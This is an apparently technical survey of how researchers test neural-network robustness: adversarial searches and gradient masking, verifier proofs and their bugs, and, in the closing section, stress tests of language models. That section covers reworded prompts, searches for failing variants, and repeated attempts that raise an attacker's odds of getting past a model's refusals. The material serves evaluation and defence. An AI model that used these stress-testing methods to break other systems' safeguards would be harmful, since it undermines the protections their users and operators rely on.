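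4. Run several unlike searches. At least one should work without gradients, and another should find perturbations on a similar undefended model and reuse them. Success by either where the gradient search failed suggests gradient masking.
5. Adapt the search to the defence. The search should attack the whole system, including any detector, with an objective that fits it. If a step such as rounding has no usable gradient, the tester can run it normally but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
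6. Plant a weakness in the system, or build a deliberately weak one, and confirm that the search finds the failure.

The tester should combine the results of different searches input by input. If one search breaks 60% of the images and another breaks the remaining 40%, accuracy under attack is zero, although neither search alone brings it below 40%.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically. They say its items are neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that some of the strongest defences don't meet all of them. The first check is also easy to pass, since even a poor guided search can beat random draws in a space with thousands of dimensions.

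### Defences that fell to stronger searches

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They adapted their searches to each defence and stayed within the limits its developers had stated. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. These figures are for each defence alone, although some developers had also proposed combining theirs with adversarial training, which means training on perturbations that a search has found. The two defences that did not mask gradients were forms of adversarial training, and they kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

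Developers then began to test their defences with adaptive searches. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But the same researchers broke all 13 of the recent defences they selected, and most were no more robust than an undefended model. Many developers had reused an adaptive search written for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

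The successful searches were simpler than the ones they replaced, and most used plain gradient search with a better objective. No single search would have broken all 13 defences, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate this kind of test. They also found that adding a defence to adversarial training often made a model less robust than adversarial training alone.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. It finds that no current defence satisfactorily combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale to large models that handle both images and text.

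### Planting a weakness

A planted weakness gives the tester a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a version that works for most image classifiers. For each test image, the tester does the following:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw many random perturbations well inside the limit, and one or more exactly at the limit.
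3. Train a new last layer that gives label 0 to the original image and the inner points, and label 1 to the points at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original search on the new network. At least one failing perturbation now exists, so a good search should find one.
5. Run a random search with about as many evaluations, to see how difficult the test is.

Zimmermann and colleagues required a search to find a planted failure on at least 95% of images. The original searches for 11 of 13 published defences scored lower. For one defence that nobody had yet broken, the search found a planted failure on only 4% of images. The code had let part of the network change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the search found a planted failure every time, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to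 at most 1%. Another defence used a detector that the original search did not account for. An adapted search lowered that defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The other two faulty searches passed. One tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this because the modified network always labels the original image correctly. The other passed because the planted weakness was too easy to find, and even random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

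A low score undermines a claim that a model is robust, but it doesn't cast doubt on the failures the search found. Four of the improved searches scored below 95% but still broke the defence they targeted.

Jung and Szyller plant weak points during training instead. They choose training images that lie close to a decision boundary and replace the correct label with the most likely wrong one. They call these images canaries. After training, they take the canaries for which the network has learned the wrong label and search for a small perturbation that restores the correct one.

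In one experiment, researchers relabelled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a network adversarially. The network learned the wrong label for 67% of these relabelled images, called canaries, and a 20-step gradient search restored the correct label on 91% of those. A conventional attack with the same radius succeeded on only 37% of ordinary images.

The gap between 91% and 37% is hard to interpret, because the canaries are mislabelled images chosen for being near a boundary. They are also less useful for testing a search than the failures that Zimmermann and colleagues plant, because a canary may have no perturbation within the limit that restores the correct label. When a search fails on a canary, the tester can't tell whether the search was weak or no such perturbation existed.

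Canaries may be more useful for comparing defences. With 1% canaries, three forms of adversarial training had similar accuracy under attack (50% to 53%), but the share of canaries the search restored ranged from 64% to 91%.

### Randomised defences and a brute-force sweep

Some defences add fresh random noise at every prediction so that an attacker cannot know exactly how the system will behave. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can help the attacker. If a classifier labels an image correctly on 95% of runs, an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If the noise were the same every time, resubmitting the image would not help the attacker.

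Lucas and colleagues compared three randomised defences with versions that reuse fixed noise. For one defence, accuracy under attack was nearly the same in both versions. The same was true of a second, provided that it averaged over at least five noisy copies of the image. The third adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 67% when the noise was fixed, but was 83% when the defence alternated between only two noise patterns.

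They conclude that most of the third defence's robustness comes from the step that removes the noise. An attacker who knows the two patterns faces little uncertainty, so the rise from 67% to 83% may be partly because the search worked poorly against the alternation.

Fixing the noise also makes a brute-force check possible. The tester picks between one and six perpendicular directions in the space of images and tries a grid of perturbations that combine only those directions. With six directions and nine values for each, the grid has up to 531,441 points. The tester then runs random sampling and PGD, restricted to the same directions, and compares their results with the grid's.

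Lucas and colleagues tried this on an ordinary network and on one with a defence called k-winners-take-all. This defence keeps only the $k$ largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can make the network's output jump. The table shows how many of the vulnerable images each search found, counting an image as vulnerable if any of the searches made the network fail on it.

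| Search within the slice | Undefended network | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random sampling | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, 1 start | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

PGD with ten starts found every vulnerable image on the undefended network, so the search worked there. On the defended network, it missed 14% of the vulnerable images, and the grid outperformed even PGD with 20 starts. This is strong evidence of masked gradients. But the method tests the search more than the model, because a sweep of six directions may find no failures even if there are some in the thousands of other directions.

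### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack combines four different searches in one fixed test, with no settings for the user to choose. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Two of the searches are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the nearest error, and the fourth is Square Attack, which needs no gradients. One of the PGD versions uses a loss based on a ratio of score differences, so multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the loss. For all but one of more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than 10%.

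AutoAttack was still the standard tool in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It is the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image models. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models in the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 track at a radius of 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. For ten of these models, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists accuracies under attack from 43.21% to 70.69%.

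For models like these, a somewhat weaker test gives almost the same result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps instead of 100, three of the four searches and a quarter of the test images. The accuracies were about 0.5% higher than on the leaderboard, and the smaller sample alone could explain that difference.

Users cannot tell from AutoAttack's results how close it came to the worst case. To estimate this in *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran a large pool of searches and recorded, for each image, the smallest perturbation any search found that made the model fail. They then scored AutoAttack against the pool across a range of radii, where 100% means it did as well as the whole pool.

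On 13 models that they had not used to design their own test, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% when the change to each pixel was limited. When the overall length of the perturbation was limited instead, its lowest score was 93.7%. A combination of searches selected from the pool did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models under the per-pixel limit and on 12 under the overall limit. AutoAttack is therefore close to the best searches in this pool, though not necessarily to the true worst case.

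Scionis and colleagues also show that a ranking at one radius may not hold at another. When they varied the limit on overall length, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. This would be a problem even with a perfect search.

A new defence can also happen to defeat a fixed test. RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it accepts for this reason, and it invites adaptive tests, especially where AutoAttack issues a warning that its robustness estimate may be too high. A leaderboard score is therefore good evidence of robustness for a conventional network with adversarial training, but weaker evidence for a model with a detector, random noise or an unusual architecture.

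### When every check passes

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network and that standard checks fail to expose. The first four checks above cover the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, and the defence showed none of them. On images from 100 ImageNet classes, at a radius of 4/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. But when Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 runs, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the noise.

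Adapting the search exposed that defence's weakness, but a search can pass all six checks and still miss the worst case. Suppose the only failures lie on a narrow peak that attracts one random start in 10,000. A search with 20 starts has a 0.2% chance of reaching it. Doubling the number of steps only moves each start closer to the top of the lower peak it was already climbing. With no limit on the perturbation, the search reaches 100% failures whether or not the narrow peak exists. It may find a planted weakness easily if the planted region is wider than the real one. Different searches may agree because they all miss the same peak.

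Pintor and colleagues similarly note that their indicators can reveal known faults in a search but cannot rule out that a stronger search would find more failures. Only a proof or, for a finite set, an exhaustive search can rule that out.

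## Proving that no failing perturbation exists

A proof can cover infinitely many perturbations because it works with ranges of values instead of single values. If every pixel of an image may change by up to 8/255, a verifier starts with the range of brightness each pixel can take. It then computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take. At the last layer it gets a lower bound on the margin of the correct label. If that bound is positive, no perturbation in the set can change the label, and the calculation is a certificate.

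### Interval bounds

The simplest ranges are intervals. A neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If each input $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the sum is largest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits:

$$\sum_j w_j x_j + b \;\le\; \sum_{w_j>0} w_j u_j + \sum_{w_j<0} w_j l_j + b$$

Swapping $u_j$ and $l_j$ gives the lower limit. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The verifier applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval, so an interval from −1 to 1 becomes 0 to 1.

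Take a network with one perturbation $\delta$, anywhere between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(\delta, 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(-\delta, 0), \qquad m = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the interval lower bound on the margin $m$ is $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$. Because this bound is negative, the verifier can't rule out a failure. No failure exists, however, because $h_1 + h_2 = |\delta| \le 1$, so the margin is always at least 0.5. The bound is loose because it allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, although one of them is always zero.

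Intervals do prove this network safe for any radius below 0.75, but the true limit is 1.5. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found a similar gap on small digit classifiers, where the best of several fast approximate methods proved safety to less than half the true safe radius when the change to each pixel was limited.

### Branch and bound

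The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the first neuron into its two cases. If $\delta \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2$ is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. If $\delta \ge 0$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $h_1$ is at most 1, so the margin is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover every perturbation, so no failing perturbation exists.

Branch and bound repeats this step as often as necessary:

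1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, stop.
2. Otherwise, pick a neuron whose input could be either negative or positive, and split the problem into those two cases.
3. Bound the margin in each case. Drop the cases with a positive bound and split the others again.
4. Stop when no cases remain, when a test run finds a real failure, or when time runs out.

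Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits a verifier needs. In the example, it can bound each neuron's output with a straight line instead of a constant: $h_1 \le (1+\delta)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-\delta)/2$. These bounds add up to 1 for every $\delta$, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the verifier doesn't need to split. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification contest, combines such linear bounds with branch and bound. In deep networks, even linear bounds are loose, so the verifier usually still has to split.

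### Exact methods and their cost

Tjeng and colleagues hand the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, a general optimisation program that accepts linear constraints and variables restricted to whole numbers. For a neuron with input $a$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $h$, they add a switch $s$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$h \ge a, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \le u\,s, \qquad h \le a - l(1-s)$$

The constraints force $h$ to be 0 when $s=0$ and to equal $a$ when $s=1$. The solver then searches the perturbation set for an input with a negative margin. If the constraints have no solution, the network is robust on that image.

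Satisfiability solvers express the same question as a logical formula. They set neurons on or off one at a time, check whether the linear constraints can still hold, and backtrack if they can't. Some also record each impossible combination to avoid trying it again. In the two-neuron network, having both neurons positive is such a combination.

Verification time grows so fast because $n$ neurons that could be on or off allow up to $2^n$ combinations. Bosman, Berger and colleagues note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, the time depends on how many neurons the bounds leave undetermined. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same 4,804 neurons. One averaged 121 undetermined neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify,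 while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

Even 121 neurons allow more than 10<sup>36</sup> combinations, but the solver explored fewer than two branches per image on average because tight bounds had removed the rest. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate limits $l$ and $u$ in the constraints with a single symmetric limit, the average time rose from 3.5 seconds to over an hour.

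These exact methods are complete verifiers, meaning that, given enough time, they return either a proof or a failing perturbation for every input. An incomplete verifier, such as a single pass of interval bounds, may return "unknown" no matter how much time it has. Complete verifiers also leave some inputs undecided under a time limit, but the tester can reduce that number by allowing more time.

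### Reporting a bracket

Since some inputs usually remain undecided, the tester should report a range for worst-case accuracy. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 test images, a search finds failing perturbations for another 200, and a verifier certifies 620. The other 80 are undecided, so worst-case accuracy is between 62% and 70%. A reader also needs the perturbation radius and the time limit per image, because a longer run could narrow the range.

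The table shows brackets that Tjeng and colleagues measured with a limit of 20 minutes per image, converted here from error rates to percent accuracy. The upper end of each bracket comes from the verifier's own search for failures. "Certified training" means the developers trained the network to lower a provable upper bound on its worst-case loss.

| Network | Radius | After PGD | Upper end | Certified | Undecided |
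|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, certified training | 0.1 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 95.62 | 0 |
| Digits, same design, trained on attacks | 0.1 | 95.90 | 95.79 | 92.79 | 3.00 |
| Digits, 500 neurons, another certified training | 0.1 | 88.49 | 85.64 | 69.19 | 16.45 |
| Digits, certified training | 0.4 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 51.02 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 107,496 neurons, certified training | 8/255 | 23.48 | 22.71 | 22.40 | 0.31 |

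When every image has been either proved robust or shown to fail, the exact accuracy can be used to measure how much a search missed. At a radius of 0.4, PGD overstated accuracy by almost ten points. PGD mostly missed images whose nearest failure was just inside the radius.

The first two networks look equally robust under PGD, but the certified figure is three points lower for the one trained on attacks. That network may be just as robust and only harder to verify. Size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify here, since the network with 500 neurons has the widest bracket and the one with 107,496 has a very narrow one.

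Certificates from different verifiers can be combined image by image, as search results can. For the network with 500 neurons, an earlier verifier had certified 372 images on which the new one ran out of time. Counting them raises the network's certified accuracy to 72.91%.

### The 2026 contest

Verifiers have become much faster since then. A standard test case is a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest, according to Ladner and colleagues, three programs solved all 186 problems about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

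*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. In the 2026 competition, 11 teams entered 13 programs. The winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, so the result does not show that verifiers can handle arbitrary perturbations to the input of a network this large. On two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, the same program proved 123 of 200 properties at a radius of only 1/255.

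The contest also included problems from six networks with state-of-the-art certified training. Before the contest, α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column counts both the certified images and those that timed out. All accuracies are in percent.

| Network | Radius | Unperturbed | Certified | Timed out | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
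| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

At 2/255, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but their brackets overlap, so the wide network could still be more robust. The 1,433 timeouts on the wide network alone used more than 16 days of computing time. Bosman and colleagues state that current verifiers do not scale to networks with billions of parameters, such as large language models.

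### The largest provably safe radius

A bracket at one radius can also favour the wrong network for a user who faces larger or smaller perturbations. Bosman and colleagues therefore looked for the largest radius at which each image is provably safe. A proof at one radius covers all smaller radii, and a failure carries over to all larger ones, so they could use a form of binary search. It needed about 12 verification runs per image to cover 200 radii.

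They tested 12 digit classifiers on 100 training images and 100 test images, leaving out any that a network misclassified without a perturbation. On the training images, one network was safe on 100% at a radius of 0.012 and another on 93%. At a radius of 0.04, the first was safe on 49% and the second on 66%. If a tester had published results for only one of these radii, the choice of radius would have determined which network appeared safer.

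For 11 of the 12 networks, the safe radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of unusually robust images. With about 100 images per network, the statistical test could easily miss moderate departures from it. For most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained on attacks, the safe radii did not fit a log-normal distribution. Networks also differed in which images had small safe radii. On test images, the average rank correlation between two networks was only 0.39.

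The method depends on the verifier answering most queries. For one CIFAR-10 network, it answered no queries on 30% of test images, even with an hour per query. After the network was trained against PGD, that share rose to 62%. Bosman and colleagues left this network out of further analysis.

A certificate holds around one input, and no useful classifier can have a certificate of fixed radius around every possible input. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) describe a classifier that takes a single number and switches labels at about 0.695. It gives 0.69 and 0.70 different labels, so it cannot have a certificate of radius 0.01 around every input. Their conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are futile goes too far, because certificates for a list of test images remain valid for those images. Any figure for the share of new images that would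 get a certificate is a statistical estimate, with the usual margin of error.

### Bounds too loose to use

A valid upper bound can be so high that it is useless. Overestimates can multiply from one step of the calculation to the next, so overestimating by a factor of ten at each of nine steps would make the bound a billion times too large.

A loose bound is not evidence against the system. Splitting the perturbation set into smaller pieces would tighten the bound, but the number of pieces grows quickly. For the optical processors that Roy and colleagues simulated, halving the range of each of the 32 knobs produces 4.3 billion pieces. The tester can instead prove a bound for much smaller tolerances, which supports a narrower claim.

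### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the network's internal values, but it certifies a changed model. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the network gives label A to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Then label A remains the most common one for every image within distance

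$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The same formula gives the distance to the boundary of a linear classifier. It was only a prediction for the original neural network, but it is guaranteed to hold for the smoothed classifier. Among all networks that give label A to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, the one whose share falls most when the image moves has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Moving the image by a distance $t$ lowers that network's share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - t/\sigma)$, so the share for every such network stays above one half at least until $t$ reaches $r$.

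The tester doesn't know $p$, so they estimate it from random draws, using a binomial lower bound. If all 1,000 noisy copies get label A, $p$ is at least 99.31% with 99.9% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified radius is then 0.62. If all 100,000 copies get label A, the radius is 0.95, so a hundred times as many runs extend it by only about half.

Each such certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A tester who tries to certify 10,000 images should allow for as many as ten false certificates.

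Smoothing only requires running the network, so it works for any architecture and for networks far too large for exact methods. But the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the developer has to deploy that instead of the original network. The smoothed classifier needs many runs for each prediction and may be less accurate because of the noise.

The radius also measures the overall length of the perturbation, not the change to each pixel. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, a radius of 0.62 guarantees safety only up to a change of about 2.8/255 per value.

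### When a proof is wrong

Verifiers can have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 programs made at least one error, either a wrong answer or a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate made 955 such errors, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 94 and α,β-CROWN made one. Vibecheck, which came second overall, made none in the 3,108 problems it solved. Two researchers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

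SobolBox, another entrant, reports that a property holds if its search over sampled inputs finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox earned credit for 204 of them but also gave two wrong answers, both on image-generating networks.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $100{,}000{,}000 + 1 - 100{,}000{,}000$ equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts the large numbers first. A margin that is barely positive in theory can be negative on the deployed machine. To allow for rounding error, a verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

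In the 2026 contest, a program got its points for a counterexample whose input was within the limits but whose output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. However, that counterexample could not refute another program's proof.

A false proof is hard to detect if nobody has a counterexample. On the two small vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The contest counted all of them as correct because no program had refuted any. But the benchmark's creators had removed most of the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers.

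Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. One consists of networks built from logical formulas, 50 with a counterexample and 50 without. SuperSimple, a basic program that runs PGD and then computes linear bounds, gave 14 wrong answers on it.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on 26 networks trained to fail on 206 chosen inputs while resisting attacks nearly everywhere else. A quick search therefore finds no failure, and the verifier has to attempt a proof. If it reports a proof, the chosen input shows that the proof is wrong.

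On the 60-problem version used in the 2026 contest, SuperSimple found none of the hidden failures. α,β-CROWN found 45, but it also gave its only wrong answer of the main track on this benchmark. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

A proof is harder to check than a counterexample, so users usually have to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to write out their proofs, which a separate, simpler program could then check step by step.

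## Language models: reworded prompts and repeated attempts

Verifiers cannot yet handle networks with billions of parameters, so testers of large language models must rely on sampling and search. They can search over the wording of the prompt. They can also send the same prompt many times, because a model that picks its words partly at random may fail on a later try.

### Sampled rewordings

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in standard benchmarks without changing the right answers. They made four kinds of change: word-level noise such as typos and split words, padding with quotation marks or blank lines, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. To check that the changes were harmless, they had a language model judge 100 questions for each combination of benchmark and change, and three experts labelled some of the riskier ones. The altered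 question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
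| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Larger models handled padding better, but size helped much less with typos. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall, but reduced the average loss from three kinds of word-level noise only from 2.79% to 2.38%.

*Brittlebench* applies each kind of change to the whole benchmark, so its figures are lower bounds on the damage that a search over individual questions could find. Even without such a search, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than any single change did.

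A single change to a benchmark also altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. The reordering is often small. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six counts as a change but still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. For split words and extra spaces around punctuation, the average correlation was between 0.87 and 0.91 when the prompt contained no worked examples. For quotation marks and newlines it was between 0.63 and 0.67, which means the order changed substantially.

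Average accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model fails on the same questions every time. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of the results in two. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{questions}}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{wordings}}[Y]\right) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{\text{wordings}}(Y)\right]$$

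Suppose one model always gets the same half of the questions right, whatever the wording, and another gets each question right under half of its wordings. Both have an accuracy of 50% and a variance of 0.25, but the variance is all in the first term for the first model and all in the second term for the second. If a tester requires a right answer under every wording, the first model still scores 50% and the second scores zero.

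For most of the open models, about half of the variance came from the wording. For the two commercial models, the share was lower, but still above 25%. Each model answered each version only once, so these shares also include any randomness in the model's answers and are upper bounds on the effect of wording.

### Searching for difficult variants

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for variants of maths problems that a model gets wrong. They used templates, which are word problems with blanks for the names, objects and numbers. In one template, the model has to work out how long someone takes to peel and then sauté a quantity of food. The solution method is the same however the blanks are filled.

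To give the search a graded score, they recorded the model's internal activations, averaged over its answer, for 200 variants it had solved. A new variant's score is the distance of its activations from that group. On the main set of templates, when a variant that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong was paired with one it got right, the wrong one had the higher score 80% of the time. The model's uncertainty about its own words was almost useless as a score.

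The search is a beam search with some randomness:

1. Start from the original problem or a random variant.
2. Change one blank at a time to produce new candidates, and add some random variants.
3. Rank the candidates with a cheap score that needs only the text of the problem. Keep a shortlist of the highest-ranked candidates and some random ones.
4. Run the model on the shortlist and compute the full score.
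5. Keep the 16 highest-scoring variants and return to step 2, for 15 rounds in all.

Mondorf and colleagues ran this on 100 templates, with up to 3,840 variants for each, and drew the same number of variants at random for comparison. Both approaches used about the same number of runs, apart from those needed to collect the 200 reference answers.

Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower on the variants that the search explored than on the original problems, and 9.7% lower on the random variants. For the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. A tester who used only random variants would have concluded that the larger model was nearly unaffected. Llama-3.1-70B was the most robust, losing 2.3% even on the searched variants.

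These losses are averages over every variant the search tried, including those from its early rounds, and accuracy was far lower on the hardest variants. Among the 5% with the highest scores, accuracy was 11% for Llama-3.1-8B, 18% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 42% for Llama-3.1-70B. After six rounds, for at least half of the templates, Llama-3.1-8B failed every variant the search had kept.

Finding one failure per template is relatively easy, even with random sampling. If only one variant in 1,000 fails, 3,840 random draws have a 98% chance of including at least one failure. The search has the advantage of finding many failures close together, which makes it easier to see what they have in common.

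### Harder problems or only reworded ones?

Keeping the logic of a problem does not keep its difficulty. In the food template, the model might have to peel 60 shrimps at 6 a minute and sauté them in batches of 20 that take 5 minutes each:

$$\frac{60}{6} + \frac{60}{20}\times 5 = 25$$

The template also allows 180 shrimps, peeled at 12 a minute and sautéed in batches of 45 that take 19 minutes each:

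$$\frac{180}{12} + \frac{180}{45}\times 19 = 91$$

Most people would find the second calculation harder, so a search that may change the numbers can lower accuracy by finding harder arithmetic, without exposing any sensitivity to wording. Some of the evidence suggests that this happens. When Mondorf and colleagues read the answers to variants with middling scores, they mostly found minor arithmetic errors. But in the answers to variants with high scores, the reasoning was often completely wrong.

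The model could learn to solve such problems, though. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on variants it had failed and tested it on templates it had not trained on. Training on the hardest third raised its accuracy from 69% to 83%, while training on the easiest third raised it only to 73%. On the hardest test variants, all of which the model had originally failed, accuracy rose to 86%.

The results are good evidence against the claim that these models can solve any problem of a given type. They are weaker evidence against the claim that rewording does not affect the models, because they do not separate the effect of changing names from the effect of changing numbers. A tester could separate the two by fixing the numbers and searching only over the names and objects. If accuracy still fell as far, the wording would be the cause. *Brittlebench* avoids this difficulty because its correct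 answers stay the same, but it doesn't search.

### Chosen and random substitutions

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared chosen and random changes at the same places in a text. In 300 passages, they randomly selected up to 5% or 30% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). For each selected token, they used the gradient to list 50 replacements likely to raise the model's loss, tried them all, and kept the one that raised it most. In the control, they replaced the same tokens with random ones.

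Random replacement of 5% of tokens raised GPT-2's loss from 3.92 to 4.81, while chosen replacement raised it to 5.38. At 30%, the losses were 8.52 and 11.03. Chosen replacement also changed more of the text the model then wrote. The result was the same for all six models in the study, although these are small and old, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

Much of the gap may come from the number of tries. The search tested 50 replacements at each position, while the control tested one. When Chan and colleagues let the search try only its first choice at each position, GPT-2's loss at 30% was 8.91, only slightly above the random control's 8.52. Part of this drop from the full search is due to a rule that leaves a token unchanged when no replacement raises the loss. A control that kept whichever of 50 random tokens raised the loss most would show how much the gradient contributes. The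 experiment is also weak evidence about rewording, since arbitrary tokens do not preserve a text's meaning.

### Repeated attempts at one prompt

Let $p$ be the probability that a single attempt at a given prompt makes the model fail. If the attempts are independent, the model withstands all $k$ of them with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

"Success" here means success for the attacker. With $p = 0.01$, the probability of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the tester also rewords the prompt at random before each attempt, this becomes a worst-of-k test, and the same formula holds with $p$ averaged over the rewordings.

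The formula can be wrong in either direction if the attempts are not independent. A model set to pick the most likely word every time gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the prompt adds little. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts than the formula predicts.

### Averaging over many prompts

A benchmark contains many prompts, each with its own $p$. Success at $k$ attempts is the share of them on which at least one of $k$ attempts makes the model fail. Its expected value is

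$$S(k) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right]$$

where the average is over prompts. The tester has to average after raising to the power $k$, not before. The three benchmarks below all have a one-attempt rate of 1%.

| How $p$ varies across prompts | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has $p = 0.01$ | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| A tenth have $p = 0.1$, the rest have $p = 0$ | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
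| Beta distribution, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 9.9$ | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |

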